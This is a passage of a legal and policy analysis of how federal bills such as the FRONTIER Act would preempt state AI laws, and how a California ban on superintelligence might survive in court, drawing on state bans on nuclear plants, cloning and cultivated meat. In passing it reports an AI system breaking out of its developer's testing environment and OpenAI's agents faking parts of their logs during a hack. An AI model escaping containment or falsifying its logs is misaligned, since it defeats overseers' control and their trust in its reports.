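Courts would have had to decide when a state law "specifically" regulates development, a phrase no existing preemption statute uses. Bullock expects they would have looked at what a law does rather than what it is called. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down part of a California law on pigs that could not walk. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, so California had banned the sale of the meat. The Court held that the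 sales ban worked as a command to the slaughterhouses.

The draft would have displaced most of California's SB 53, which deals mainly with how companies assess and control models before release. But much of SB 53's content would have remained in the federal rules, because the draft copied some of its provisions almost word for word. State attorneys general could also have sought injunctions under the federal rules, a power that SB 53 does not expressly give California's attorney general. California would have lost other laws without a replacement. Trahan's office said these included the law requiring companies to summarize their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

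The draft defined development to include training, so New York could not have enforced the limits on training in RAISE Act 2.0. Its attorney general would have been more likely to keep the power to ask a court to restrict a model's deployment. Even then, a company could have objected if the state required safety tests before release, because the draft treated the decision that a model is ready as part of development.

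**California's cap on self-improvement** is the hardest case of the four. A company might use a model already on the market to design the next one, and California could have argued that it was only regulating the use of a deployed model. But the cap is meant to slow the development of the next model, so a court that followed *National Meat* would probably have sided with the company.

**An outright ban** on developing superintelligence would have been the easiest of the four to strike down, because it regulates only development. A state could instead have banned the sale and use of superintelligence. That ban might have survived, because the draft expressly protected state laws on distributing and using AI, whereas California had no exception for sales to rely on in *National Meat*. Even so, a company could still have built a superintelligence in San Francisco and offered it to customers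 in Nevada.

A state might also have tried a law that never mentions AI, such as a ban on any activity with a substantial risk of killing thousands of people. Bullock explains in another commentary that experts disagree about what makes a law "generally applicable", beyond not singling out AI. A law this broad would also cover chemical plants and virus laboratories. The state would have to prove in each case that the risk was real, and avoiding that is one of the main reasons to ban superintelligence specifically.

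### Supporters and opponents

Three Republicans and three Democrats backed the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned against falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The two main sponsors argued in an op-ed that an AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

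House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", as quoted in McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Public Citizen called it a "disastrous proposal", according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. Some industry and labor groups also opposed it. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House, which wanted preemption, was skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

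*How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, raises the objection most relevant to superintelligence. It argues that the seemingly sensible split between development and deployment fails because developers do all the core safety work. A state that can regulate only deployment can forbid a company to use a dangerous chatbot in schools but cannot make the company train a safer one, and it cannot act against a superintelligence until somebody deploys it.

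Three years could also be a long time in AI. Bullock thinks AI might have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it takes only two, the draft could have blocked state bans for the whole period in which one would have been useful. He concluded that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but he would accept a trade in which federal audits, transparency rules and incident reports replaced state laws on those subjects only.

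### The FRONTIER Act

The same six sponsors came close to that trade on July 23, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which turns the draft's rules on frontier models into a separate bill. OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face hack, and Houchin referred to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

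The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, so "new" presumably means any obligations beyond the federal ones, not just those passed later. The summary doesn't mention a three-year limit on this ban. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate how people use and deploy AI.

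| State measure | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Mostly blocked | Mostly blocked |
| New York's proposed limits on computing | Blocked for training | Not named, but the state would lose the reports and examiners it needs |
| California's proposed cap on self-improvement | Probably blocked | Not named, but the state would lose mandatory disclosures and audits |
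| Ban on developing superintelligence | Blocked | Not named, but open to challenge |

New York and California could therefore keep the power to limit computing but lose most of their ways to find out how much a company uses. This would be less of a problem for a ban, which can take effect without regular reports. But prosecutors would still have to learn about a secret training run, most likely from an employee or a subpoena.

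In place of the state rules, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew the final order after finding that the danger continued. An order would also cover new models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, unless the secretary decided otherwise, so a company could not simply copy the suspended model's abilities into a successor. The fine for disobeying an order would be up to $10 million a day.

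This is a much stronger power than any in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but the secretary would have to find a "present or impending" risk of catastrophe. The catastrophe itself would not have to be close, but the risk could still be hard to show for a superintelligence that is in training and has shown no dangerous behavior. The president can also fire the secretary, and may care more about staying ahead of China.

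The bill's reporting rules are better suited to recent accidents because any loss of control of a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. Under these rules, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack. Officials could raise the bill's computing threshold above 10^26 operations but could not lower it to cover smaller models that proved dangerous.

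A company fighting a state ban would argue that the FRONTIER Act displaces the ban even without naming it. The bill's standard for acceptable risk is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and its emergency orders are temporary. The company would say that Congress had chosen to allow frontier models on those terms, and that a permanent state ban would undo that choice. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about airbags in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices, and the Court held that the federal rules displaced a lawsuit over a car's lack of an airbag. It reached this result even though the statute's preemption clause did not cover the suit.

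The state would answer that Congress listed three subjects and could have added a fourth. But the bill's list of protected state laws doesn't include a ban on development either. Sponsors who wanted to leave the question to the states could add a sentence to the bill saying so.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that two House committees received the bill on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

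### Federal floors and ceilings

Congress can set federal rules as a floor, which states may exceed, or as a ceiling, which they may not. Both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would set ceilings on the subjects they cover. For example, the June draft would give companies 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, whereas New York's law gives them 72 hours. New York could not enforce its shorter deadline under the draft, but it could if the federal deadline were a floor.

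House proposals in November 2026 would instead keep stronger state laws in force. The Center for American Progress (2025) had recommended the Clean Air Act as a model because it sets a federal baseline and lets states adopt stronger protections. The act broadly does this for factories and power plants, but it generally prevents states from setting their own emission standards for new cars. California can get permission to set its own standards, and other states can then copy them. Carmakers sell the same product across the country, and AI companies would say they do too.

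A federal floor would clearly protect SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It might not protect a ban on superintelligence, because a company could argue that a ban is a different kind of law from a reporting rule, not a stronger version of one. Supporters of a ban would want Congress to write into the law that states may also prohibit development. Even then, a company could challenge the ban under other parts of the Constitution.

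### After the November 2026 election

Because of the November election, Republicans will no longer control both chambers of Congress after January 3, 2027. Until then, their leaders can try to attach preemption to a must-pass bill, as they did with the defense bill in 2025. After that, they will need Democratic votes even for a budget bill, the kind of bill they used for the ten-year moratorium. Every Democratic senator who voted in July 2025 voted to remove that moratorium, so another broad one is very unlikely to pass in 2027.

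Congress could still pass a trade like the FRONTIER Act. Three House Democrats sponsored it, and their party may accept losing some state laws in exchange for federal audits and emergency powers. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that preemption had brought Trahan significant pushback. Democrats will also have more power to demand a federal floor instead, which would let states set stricter rules. The most likely result in 2027 is that the two parties fail to agree and Congress leaves state laws alone.

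That would help California and New York keep their current laws, but Democrats in Congress might not defend a ban on superintelligence. In 2024, eight of California's Democratic members opposed SB 1047, a much milder bill. If California passed a ban, some of them might well join Republicans to override it.

President Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, can veto any bill the new Congress passes. Congress can override a veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A veto could stop a federal floor, a federal ban like the one Bernie Sanders proposed, or a law to end the Justice Department's campaign against state AI laws.

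But if Trump and Congress block each other's bills, the states keep their present powers, because a veto cannot preempt state law. The administration then has to rely on lawsuits and conditions on federal money. Congress could try to limit those too, for example by using an annual spending bill to deny money to the AI Litigation Task Force. Trump would then have to accept that restriction or veto the whole bill and risk a government shutdown.

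## Earlier state bans on nuclear plants, uranium mining, cloning and other technologies

States have banned new nuclear plants, uranium mining, human cloning, cultivated meat and attempts to change the weather. As long as Congress leaves AI development to the states, a legislature considering a ban on superintelligence can look to these bans as examples. Two of them reached the Supreme Court, which upheld both even though the federal government sided with the companies challenging them. But none of these bans put a large local industry at risk, as a California ban on superintelligence would.

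### California's moratorium on new nuclear plants

California's Proposition 15, a 1976 initiative, would have required the state to judge whether methods of nuclear waste disposal were safe. Shortly before the vote, the legislature passed milder laws, and voters rejected the initiative. One of the new laws barred the state's Energy Commission from certifying any new nuclear plant until it found that a federal agency had approved a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste. The legislature could nullify that finding.

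Reactors were running out of room for their used fuel. The U.S. Supreme Court later noted that about 8,000 metric tons had accumulated and that the total was projected to reach 72,000 by the year 2000.

Two utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978. Federal law put the federal government in charge of nuclear safety, while states kept their traditional authority over matters such as how much electricity they needed and what it should cost. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a moratorium "grounded in safety concerns" would be invalid, so the law's validity depended on its purpose.

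California maintained that the law's purpose was economic. Without a permanent place for the waste, storage pools could fill up and reactors might have to close, leaving the state with expensive plants that could not run. The legislative committee behind the law had described the waste problem as "largely economic or the result of poor planning, *not* safety related." The Court accepted this, reasoning that federal approval of a reactor meant it was safe to build, but not that building it was a wise use of money.

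The utilities had good reasons to be suspicious, because the law did not tell the commission to consider costs and came out of a campaign that was mostly about safety. The Court declined to investigate the legislature's motive, partly because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons. It also thought this would be pointless, since a state could stop new plants anyway by rejecting them one at a time on economic grounds. If states were misusing that authority, Congress could take it away. Justices Blackmun and Stevens agreed with the result but would have let a state ban new plants for safety reasons too.

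A state that banned superintelligence today could give its real reason, because Congress has not reserved AI safety to the federal government. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, companies would argue that catastrophic risk was now a federal subject, and a state might then need another reason for its ban. It could cite lost jobs or the strain that large training runs put on the electricity grid. But California won in 1983 because Congress had left states in charge of electricity supply, and no federal statute gives them similar authority over computing. The economic reason would also be hard to believe if the bill's sponsors had focused on human extinction in the hearings.

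The 1983 ruling let California refuse new reactors, but it would not have allowed some milder regulation. The Court said the state clearly could not have told utilities how to build or operate a reactor, even for economic reasons, because that would have conflicted with federal licensing. A federal AI law might similarly displace a state's audits and safety standards but still leave room for a ban.

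Legislators could also copy the moratorium's condition for ending. A state could forbid superintelligence until a federal agency approved a demonstrated method of keeping it under human control, which would answer the objection that a ban is permanent. A federal agency that wanted to beat China might approve a weak method, but the 1976 law guarded against a similar problem by requiring the state's own commission to find that the condition had been met and letting the legislature reject that finding.

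California has not approved a new nuclear plant since 1976, and the country still has no permanent disposal site for waste from power reactors. It is less clear how much the moratorium changed, since utilities across the United States stopped ordering reactors for about three decades after 1978, largely because of high costs and weak demand. Californians also continued to get nuclear power from Arizona, where Southern California Edison owns part of the Palo Verde plant. An AI company could serve Californians from another state even more easily, because it would not need a power line to reach them.

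### Virginia's ban on uranium mining

The largest uranium deposit in the United States lies at Coles Hill, Virginia. The state banned uranium mining on private land in 1983, and a company that wanted to mine the deposit eventually sued. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban by six votes to three in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), but no opinion won a majority.

The dispute arose because states may regulate mining on private land, while the federal government regulates the safety of the next steps, which are milling (extracting uranium from the ore) and storing the radioactive leftovers, called tailings. The company argued that Virginia was really worried about milling and tailings, and had banned mining to prevent them.

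- Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Kavanaugh, looked at what Virginia had done and refused to search for hidden motives. According to SCOTUSblog's *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted*, he warned that such searches would encourage legislatures to hide their reasons, and could make a ban valid in one state and an identical ban invalid in another.
- Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, thought Gorsuch had gone further than the case required. She agreed that Virginia's motive was irrelevant here, because federal law did not regulate the mining itself.
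- Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Breyer and Alito, would have struck down the ban. He argued that a state may not use its authority over one activity as a pretext for regulating another that Congress has reserved.

A state law's purpose therefore still matters when the law covers something the federal government licenses. In a law review note on the decision, Hogan points out that Gorsuch and Ginsburg both accepted this for nuclear safety but disagreed about how hard judges should look for legislators' hidden intentions. Ginsburg and Breyer have since left the Court, so the outcome of the next such case is harder to predict.

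The decision would help a state most if Congress regulated the release of AI models but not their training, which comes before release as mining comes before milling. A state could then ban the training of a superintelligence. Under Gorsuch's or Ginsburg's approach, a company could not defeat the ban by showing that legislators were motivated by fear of what the finished system would do, though under Roberts's it might. If Congress regulated training too, as the FRONTIER Act would through its emergency powers, the case would be closer to the nuclear one, and the state's purpose could become decisive.

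Virginia's law also controlled the uranium deposit completely because nobody could move it to North Carolina, an advantage that no state would have with AI.

### California's ban on human cloning

California's cloning law of 1997 is the closest precedent for one state forbidding a line of research before anyone else. In February of that year, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult animal's cell. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning on March 4, but his order did not prohibit privately funded research.

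California State Senator Patrick Johnston proposed a five-year moratorium on human cloning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Rush by States to Ban Cloning Draws Ire, Again and Again* describes it as an alternative to both commercially driven research and a permanent ban. Johnston wanted a public debate before scientific achievement and the market drowned out people's questions. The legislature agreed, and California became the first state to enact a comprehensive ban on human cloning, according to Quintero's *Cloning Californians* (2002). Violators could lose their business or medical licenses and face administrative penalties.

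The law also required the state to appoint experts to study the subject. The committee of twelve, which included doctors, lawyers and a specialist in religion, first met in May 1999 and reported in January 2002. It recommended a ban with no expiration date on reproductive cloning, which aims to produce a child. It thought the strongest argument for the ban was that nobody had shown the procedure to be safe. People who wanted to clone humans would have to persuade a later legislature to lift the ban.

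The committee also agreed unanimously that California should allow, but regulate, the cloning of embryos for medical research. State Senator Dede Alpert followed this approach in SB 1230, which made the ban on reproductive cloning permanent before the moratorium expired at the end of 2002. She acted because it was unclear what the federal government would do, according to California Healthline's *Lawmakers Offer Bills to Ban Reproductive Cloning, Permit Embryonic Stem Cell Research*. *Section 24185* of the California Health and Safety Code (2024) still states that "No person shall clone a human being".

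Other states followed slowly. Quintero counted four more bans by early 2002, in Louisiana, Michigan, Rhode Island and Virginia, and a Missouri law that only limited state funding. Legislators in 17 other states had proposed cloning laws without passing them. Penalties ranged from $50,000 per incident in Virginia to ten years in prison in Michigan. By the late 2000s about 15 states had laws on human cloning, most of which prohibited reproductive cloning.

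Congress never passed a ban on reproductive cloning, though almost none of its members defended the practice. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended in 2002 that the country ban reproductive cloning and reconsider the ban within five years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). The House voted to ban all human cloning, including for research, but the Senate could not agree on whether to allow cloning for research. States were not the only regulators, since the Food and Drug Administration says that anyone who wants to clone a person needs its permission.

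The first state to ban a technology can therefore set an example even if Congress never follows it. The history also supports starting with a time limit. A California committee studied the question during the state's five-year ban, and the legislature renewed the ban on the committee's recommendation. But the committee reported more than four years after the law passed, and a similar report on superintelligence might arrive after somebody had built it.

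The analogy between cloning and superintelligence is weakest on commercial interests. No major company planned to make money from cloned babies, and biotechnology firms could support the ban because it didn't restrict their research. California even pays for research cloning through a state agency, according to The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning*. Leading AI companies, by contrast, have made very capable general AI their main goal. Nobody is known to have cloned a human anywhere, including in states without a ban, so the law may have succeeded only because hardly anyone wanted to break it.

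Cloning also had a natural line between forbidden and permitted work. California's law lets scientists clone embryos for research but forbids them to try to start a pregnancy with one, which is a distinct physical act. AI developers reach higher capabilities by doing more of what they already do, so an inspector could not tell from any single step that a system was about to become a superintelligence.

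The committee recommended that legislators define cloning broadly and let an agency update the details as the science changed, and Alpert's bill gave the health department that power. A superintelligence ban could do the same, although the agency would face much more pressure from the AI industry.

### Cultivated meat

Producers grow cultivated meat from animal cells without raising or slaughtering an animal. In 2024 Florida became the first state to ban making or selling it. Eight states had restricted its sale or manufacture by 2026, according to RFD-TV's *Alternative Protein Laws Keep Changing Across Farm States*. Quartz's *Seven states have banned a product most people couldn't buy* reports that Mississippi's legislators passed their ban unanimously.

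Upside Foods, a California company that grows chicken from cells, challenged Florida's ban, arguing that the federal poultry inspection law preempted it. WUSF's *Federal appeals court upholds Florida's ban on lab-grown meat* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court rejected that argument on March 23, 2026, and that the ban remains in effect. The federal law stops states from adding their own rules on a poultry plant's premises, facilities and operations. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Eleventh Circuit Takes Up Florida's Ban on Cell-Cultured Meat* explains that the court saw Florida's law as a "pure product ban", which did not tell Upside how to make its chicken. The judges compared it to state bans on foie gras and horsemeat, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida's Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods' Appeal* (2026).

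A ban on selling superintelligence would resemble the Florida law, but a ban on developing it would control what happens inside a company's laboratory. If Congress gave AI laboratories the same protection from state regulation that poultry plants have, courts would be much more likely to strike down the development ban than the sales ban.

Texas has banned sales of cultivated meat from September 2025 to September 2027. Upside and Wildtype, which makes cultivated salmon, sued the day after the ban took effect. In January 2026 a federal judge rejected the preemption argument but let the companies pursue their claim under the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state laws that favor local businesses. Upside has a similar claim in Florida. No ruling on either claim is known.

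Under this claim, a state's economic purpose counts against its law. Texas could therefore lose its meat ban, even though giving an economic reason saved California's nuclear moratorium. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents the companies, quotes a leading sponsor of the Texas bill as saying that its goal was "to protect our agriculture industry". Bloomberg Law's *Texas Ban on Lab-Grown Meat Can Continue, but So Can Challenge* (2026) reports that the judge heard a long argument about the state's motives.

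Legislators who want to ban superintelligence should therefore be careful about which economic reasons they add as a backup in case Congress takes over AI safety regulation. Keeping electricity reliable would be a fairly harmless reason. Protecting local workers or companies from AI built elsewhere would be riskier, because it would make the ban look protectionist. A California ban would mainly restrict California's own companies, so it would be hard to accuse the state of favoring local business.

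Both meat bans stayed in force while the lawsuits continued. National Agricultural Law Center (2026) reports that the Texas judge refused to suspend the state's ban partly because the companies had little business there to lose. That reasoning would not apply to a superintelligence ban in California, where frontier developers have far more to lose.

South Dakota's treatment of cultivated meat suggests another reason to begin with a moratorium. Governor Larry Rhoden vetoed a permanent ban in February 2026 because it covered lawful products that the federal government regulates. He then signed a ban that lasts from July 2026 to June 2031, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *S.D. Governor Signs Lab-Grown Meat Moratorium*. A governor who would veto a permanent ban on superintelligence might accept a five-year ban.

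### Weather modification

Tennessee banned weather modification in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Some supporters worried about real proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and others believed the false theory that aircraft trails contain secret chemicals. In Florida, violators face up to five years in prison and a fine of $100,000. No court is known to have ruled on any of the three laws.

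The federal law on weather modification resembles AI transparency laws. Since 1972, it has required people who try to change the weather to report their activities to the Commerce Department, but not to get permission. A state could argue that its ban leaves this duty intact, because a company that doesn't try to change the weather has nothing to report. It could make the same argument about an AI ban if Congress passed a law that only required developers to disclose risks. A court ruling on a state weather modification ban would help test that argument, but an airline or cloud-seeding company might win on a ground irrelevant to AI, such as federal control of airspace.

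These laws also define the banned activity by its purpose. Tennessee and Florida forbid people to release substances into the air for the "express purpose" of affecting the weather, so a factory whose smoke happens to affect the weather does not break the law. A state could similarly forbid training a model for the purpose of creating superintelligence, and use a company's public statements as evidence of that purpose. Companies would then presumably stop making such statements and describe their goal differently.

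### How superintelligence compares

| Ban | Federal statute in the field | Size of the local industry | Ease of moving elsewhere | Ease of definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear plants, California | Covers safety, leaves economics to states | Large utilities, but their existing plants could keep running | Hard, though utilities can import power | Easy |
| Uranium mining, Virginia | Does not cover mining on private land | One proposed mine | Impossible for the deposit | Easy |
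| Reproductive cloning, California | No ban, but a federal agency requires permission | None | Easy | Fairly easy |
| Cultivated meat, Florida and Texas | Covers inspection, not whether states allow sales | Almost none | Easy; the challengers are in California | Easy |
| Weather modification, three states | Requires reports | Very small | Easy for a company, useless for changing local weather | Fairly easy, but depends on purpose |
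| Superintelligence, California | None yet | Many of the world's leading AI companies | Easy for computing, harder for staff | Hard |

A state ban on superintelligence would compare best with earlier state bans on the issue of federal preemption. Congress had regulated nuclear power for decades when California restricted new nuclear plants, and had regulated poultry since 1957 when Florida banned cultivated meat, yet both states won on preemption. A state that banned superintelligence before Congress passed an AI law would start from a stronger position, although Congress could weaken it at any time.

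The biggest political difference is the size of the local industry that a ban would hurt. Florida and Texas have many ranchers and hardly any cultivated meat companies, so their legislators pleased a powerful local industry at the expense of a weak one from California. A superintelligence ban in California would hurt a powerful local industry. The nuclear moratorium offers a partial solution because it stopped new plants but left existing ones alone. A state could likewise let companies keep selling and improving ordinary AI. That would preserve most of their current revenue, but investors have also put money into these companies because they expect much more capable systems later.

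AI development is more mobile than uranium mining but less mobile than cultivated meat production, because a company can move its computing far more easily than its researchers. Mobility matters more for superintelligence than for any of the other technologies. Florida's ban on cultivated meat achieves its aim if nobody sells the meat there, even if people eat it in California. But a superintelligence built in Nevada could endanger Californians as much as one built in San Francisco.

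A nuclear plant is also easy to recognize and slow to build. In the 1983 case, the Supreme Court noted that new plants needed 12 to 14 years of planning, so California lost little when the lawsuit took five years. Companies train AI models in months, so if a judge suspended a ban on superintelligence during a five-year lawsuit, a company could build a superintelligence before the state won.

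## A model state ban tested against the Constitution and against evasion

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a better starting point for a California ban than the earlier state bans, none of which has wording that California could simply reuse for superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in Congress on September 23, 2026. California could copy most of it, but a state law would not reach as far as a federal one, and several clauses would need changes to survive in court.

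### What California could copy

The federal bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. It would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such a system. Companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

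| Federal bill | Could California copy it? |
|---|---|
| Ban on building or deploying superintelligence | Yes, for work, sales and use in California |
| Pause above 10^25 operations | Yes, for work in California |
| Department that reviews plans and grants charters | Yes, as a state agency without authority over federal projects |
| Supervised destruction of any superintelligence | Only for copies that California's courts can reach |
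| Up to 20 years in prison | Yes |
| "Corporate death penalty" | Partly |
| Export controls and international agreements | No |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, does not explain the term "corporate death penalty", but it usually means dissolving a company. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so California could not dissolve them, but it could bar them from doing business in the state. The sponsors also want the United States to seek a worldwide ban. California cannot do this because the Constitution forbids states from making treaties.

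California could lawfully copy the pause but would have good reason not to. A pause at 10^25 operations would stop companies from training ordinary successors to their current products. That would put far more jobs and tax revenue at risk than a ban on superintelligence alone.

Suppose, then, that California passed a law with these six parts:

1. Nobody may knowingly develop a superintelligence in California, in whole or in part, or direct its development from California.
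2. Nobody may sell, release or use a superintelligence in California.
3. No company may devote more than a fixed amount of computing to AI systems that design or train their own successors, if its staff in California run or direct the work.
4. Companies that train large models must keep records of their training runs and automated research, wherever the machines are, and give them to the state on request.
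5. Violators face injunctions, fines and prison.
6. The ban ends when a state commission finds that someone has demonstrated a reliable way to keep superintelligence under human control, unless the legislature rejects the finding.

The last part follows California's nuclear moratorium. The drafters could borrow their definition of "develop" from U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate bill that counts even a company's "taking steps to initiate a training run" as developing a system. California could then act before the system existed.

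### Three possible triggers

The ban needs a trigger, a fact that makes the work illegal. The trigger could be what a system can do, how much computing power its training uses, or how much of the research is done by AI.

A capability trigger fits the danger most closely, but small changes in wording greatly change what it covers. The sponsors' summary of September 3 covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Today's best models arguably do that already, so prosecutors could have targeted products that millions of people use. The bill as introduced covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A court would have to decide whether to compare the system with an average adult or with the best expert, and who draws up the list of domains. A company could build a system that outperformed every scientist and hacker,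 leave it mediocre at everything else, and argue that the ban didn't apply because the system didn't beat humans in "most" domains or tasks.

Another definition, from the 2025 Senate bill, includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes federal bills. If a ban covered only systems with both, a company could sell one that answered any question brilliantly but took no action by itself.

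The September summary had one phrase worth keeping, which covered systems that somebody could easily modify to reach the forbidden level. Without it, a company could stop just short of superintelligence in San Francisco and finish the work in Nevada.

The federal bill uses "superintelligence precursor characteristics" to catch dangerous systems earlier. Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. It says the bill would ban systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan calls self-modification a warning sign. California should use the characteristics only as warning signs. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs during the Hugging Face hack, so a ban on any system able to deceive people would cover existing models.

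Training compute is much easier to measure, but it is becoming a poor guide to capability. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A ban that started at 10^26 would not have covered them.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would catch more of these models along with many routine ones, and it would also go out of date. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year to reach the same capability, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years. Companies would also argue about which computing counts toward the threshold. A developer may use a lot of computing to generate training data with an older model, or divide the work among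 several models and combine them later.

Automated AI research is the third candidate trigger, and officials could measure it while the work was going on. Like the cap in California's 2026 plan, this trigger would cover too much if it included every engineer with a coding assistant, and too little if a company relied on human researchers. A company could also buy the results of automated research from a laboratory in another state.

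California could use all three for different purposes. Companies would have to keep records if their training compute passed a threshold, set low enough to include efficient models. The cap on automated research would stop risky work early, and the capability test would define the most serious crime. If a judge struck down the capability test, the cap could remain in force, provided the legislature made clear that each part should stand alone.

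### Conduct in other states

Companies would certainly challenge the ban under the dormant Commerce Clause. The leading case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), favors California. The Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, including pigs raised in other states. As Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) explains, the justices unanimously rejected the idea that a law is almost automatically invalid if it controls commerce in other states. Even an industry memo, American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), accepts that practical effects in other states are not enough on their own to invalidate a law.

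A company could still challenge the ban under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which weighs a neutral law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. In the pork case, five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and six thought courts could do this kind of balancing. California won because only four justices held both views. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan accepted the test but saw no substantial burden, while Justice Barrett saw one but thought judges could not weigh it against moral benefits.

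A superintelligence ban would impose a larger burden than California's pork rules. A pork producer can build special pens for the Californian market, but Kevin Frazier of Texas Law argues in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* that AI companies cannot train a separate frontier model for each state. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, carries a related argument that one state's preferences could deny a product to all Americans. Companies would add that the local benefit is small if someone can build the same system in Nevada.

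These two complaints do not fit together well, because a ban that companies can easily escape by moving to Nevada does little harm to the rest of the country, and one they cannot easily escape gives Californians real protection. Companies would need to show that the ban does great harm to commerce and almost no good, which is hard when the benefit at stake is preventing mass death. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that the costs of some state AI proposals substantially outweigh their in-state benefits, but the firm has invested in the companies concerned.

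The ban on development is also easier to defend than the pork law, because it governs work inside California. The ban on sales resembles the pork law more closely, and companies could comply by refusing Californian customers. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* argues that the constitutionality of a state's internet rules should depend partly on whether a service can tell which state a user is in. AI companies can usually tell, at least well enough to block most Californians.

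A broader draft would forbid any company that does business in California to develop superintelligence anywhere. It would be much harder to evade but probably unconstitutional. A footnote in the pork decision left open the possibility that a state law could exceed the state's territorial authority even if it didn't violate the dormant Commerce Clause. *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality* notes that the Due Process Clause forbids punitive damages for conduct that was lawful where it occurred. It also quotes Justice Alito's view that a state may not regulate conduct with "little if any connection" to its legitimate interests.

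California should limit the law to people who build superintelligence, or direct that work, from California. The state could argue that superintelligence has a strong connection to its interests wherever someone builds it, because Californians could die. But that reasoning would let any state regulate any sufficiently dangerous activity in the country, and few judges would accept it.

Legislators would also have to describe their purpose carefully. The RAISE Act's sponsor promised to keep people safe across the "city, state, country, and world", which Frazier treats as an admission of overreach. The findings in a California ban should refer to the safety of Californians.

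Some opponents want courts to go beyond existing doctrine. Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes that courts first ask whether a state law undermines what the union needs to function. It does so partly because the pork decision weakened the older test. A ban on what may be the country's most important technology would be a tempting first case for the new approach.

### Free speech

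Companies would argue that the ban violates the First Amendment because developing AI consists of writing code and doing research. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court described the creation of information as speech, and several lower courts have held that the First Amendment protects source code. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI raises far more speech problems than older technologies that states have regulated. On this view, a ban on superintelligence would forbid a tool for speech because it is too capable.

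California would answer that the ban regulates what a machine does. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech, but that the government may regulate its function if the rule serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression. A ban on running a dangerous training process would apply regardless of any views expressed in the model's output. The Supreme Court also has not recognized a general right to conduct experiments.

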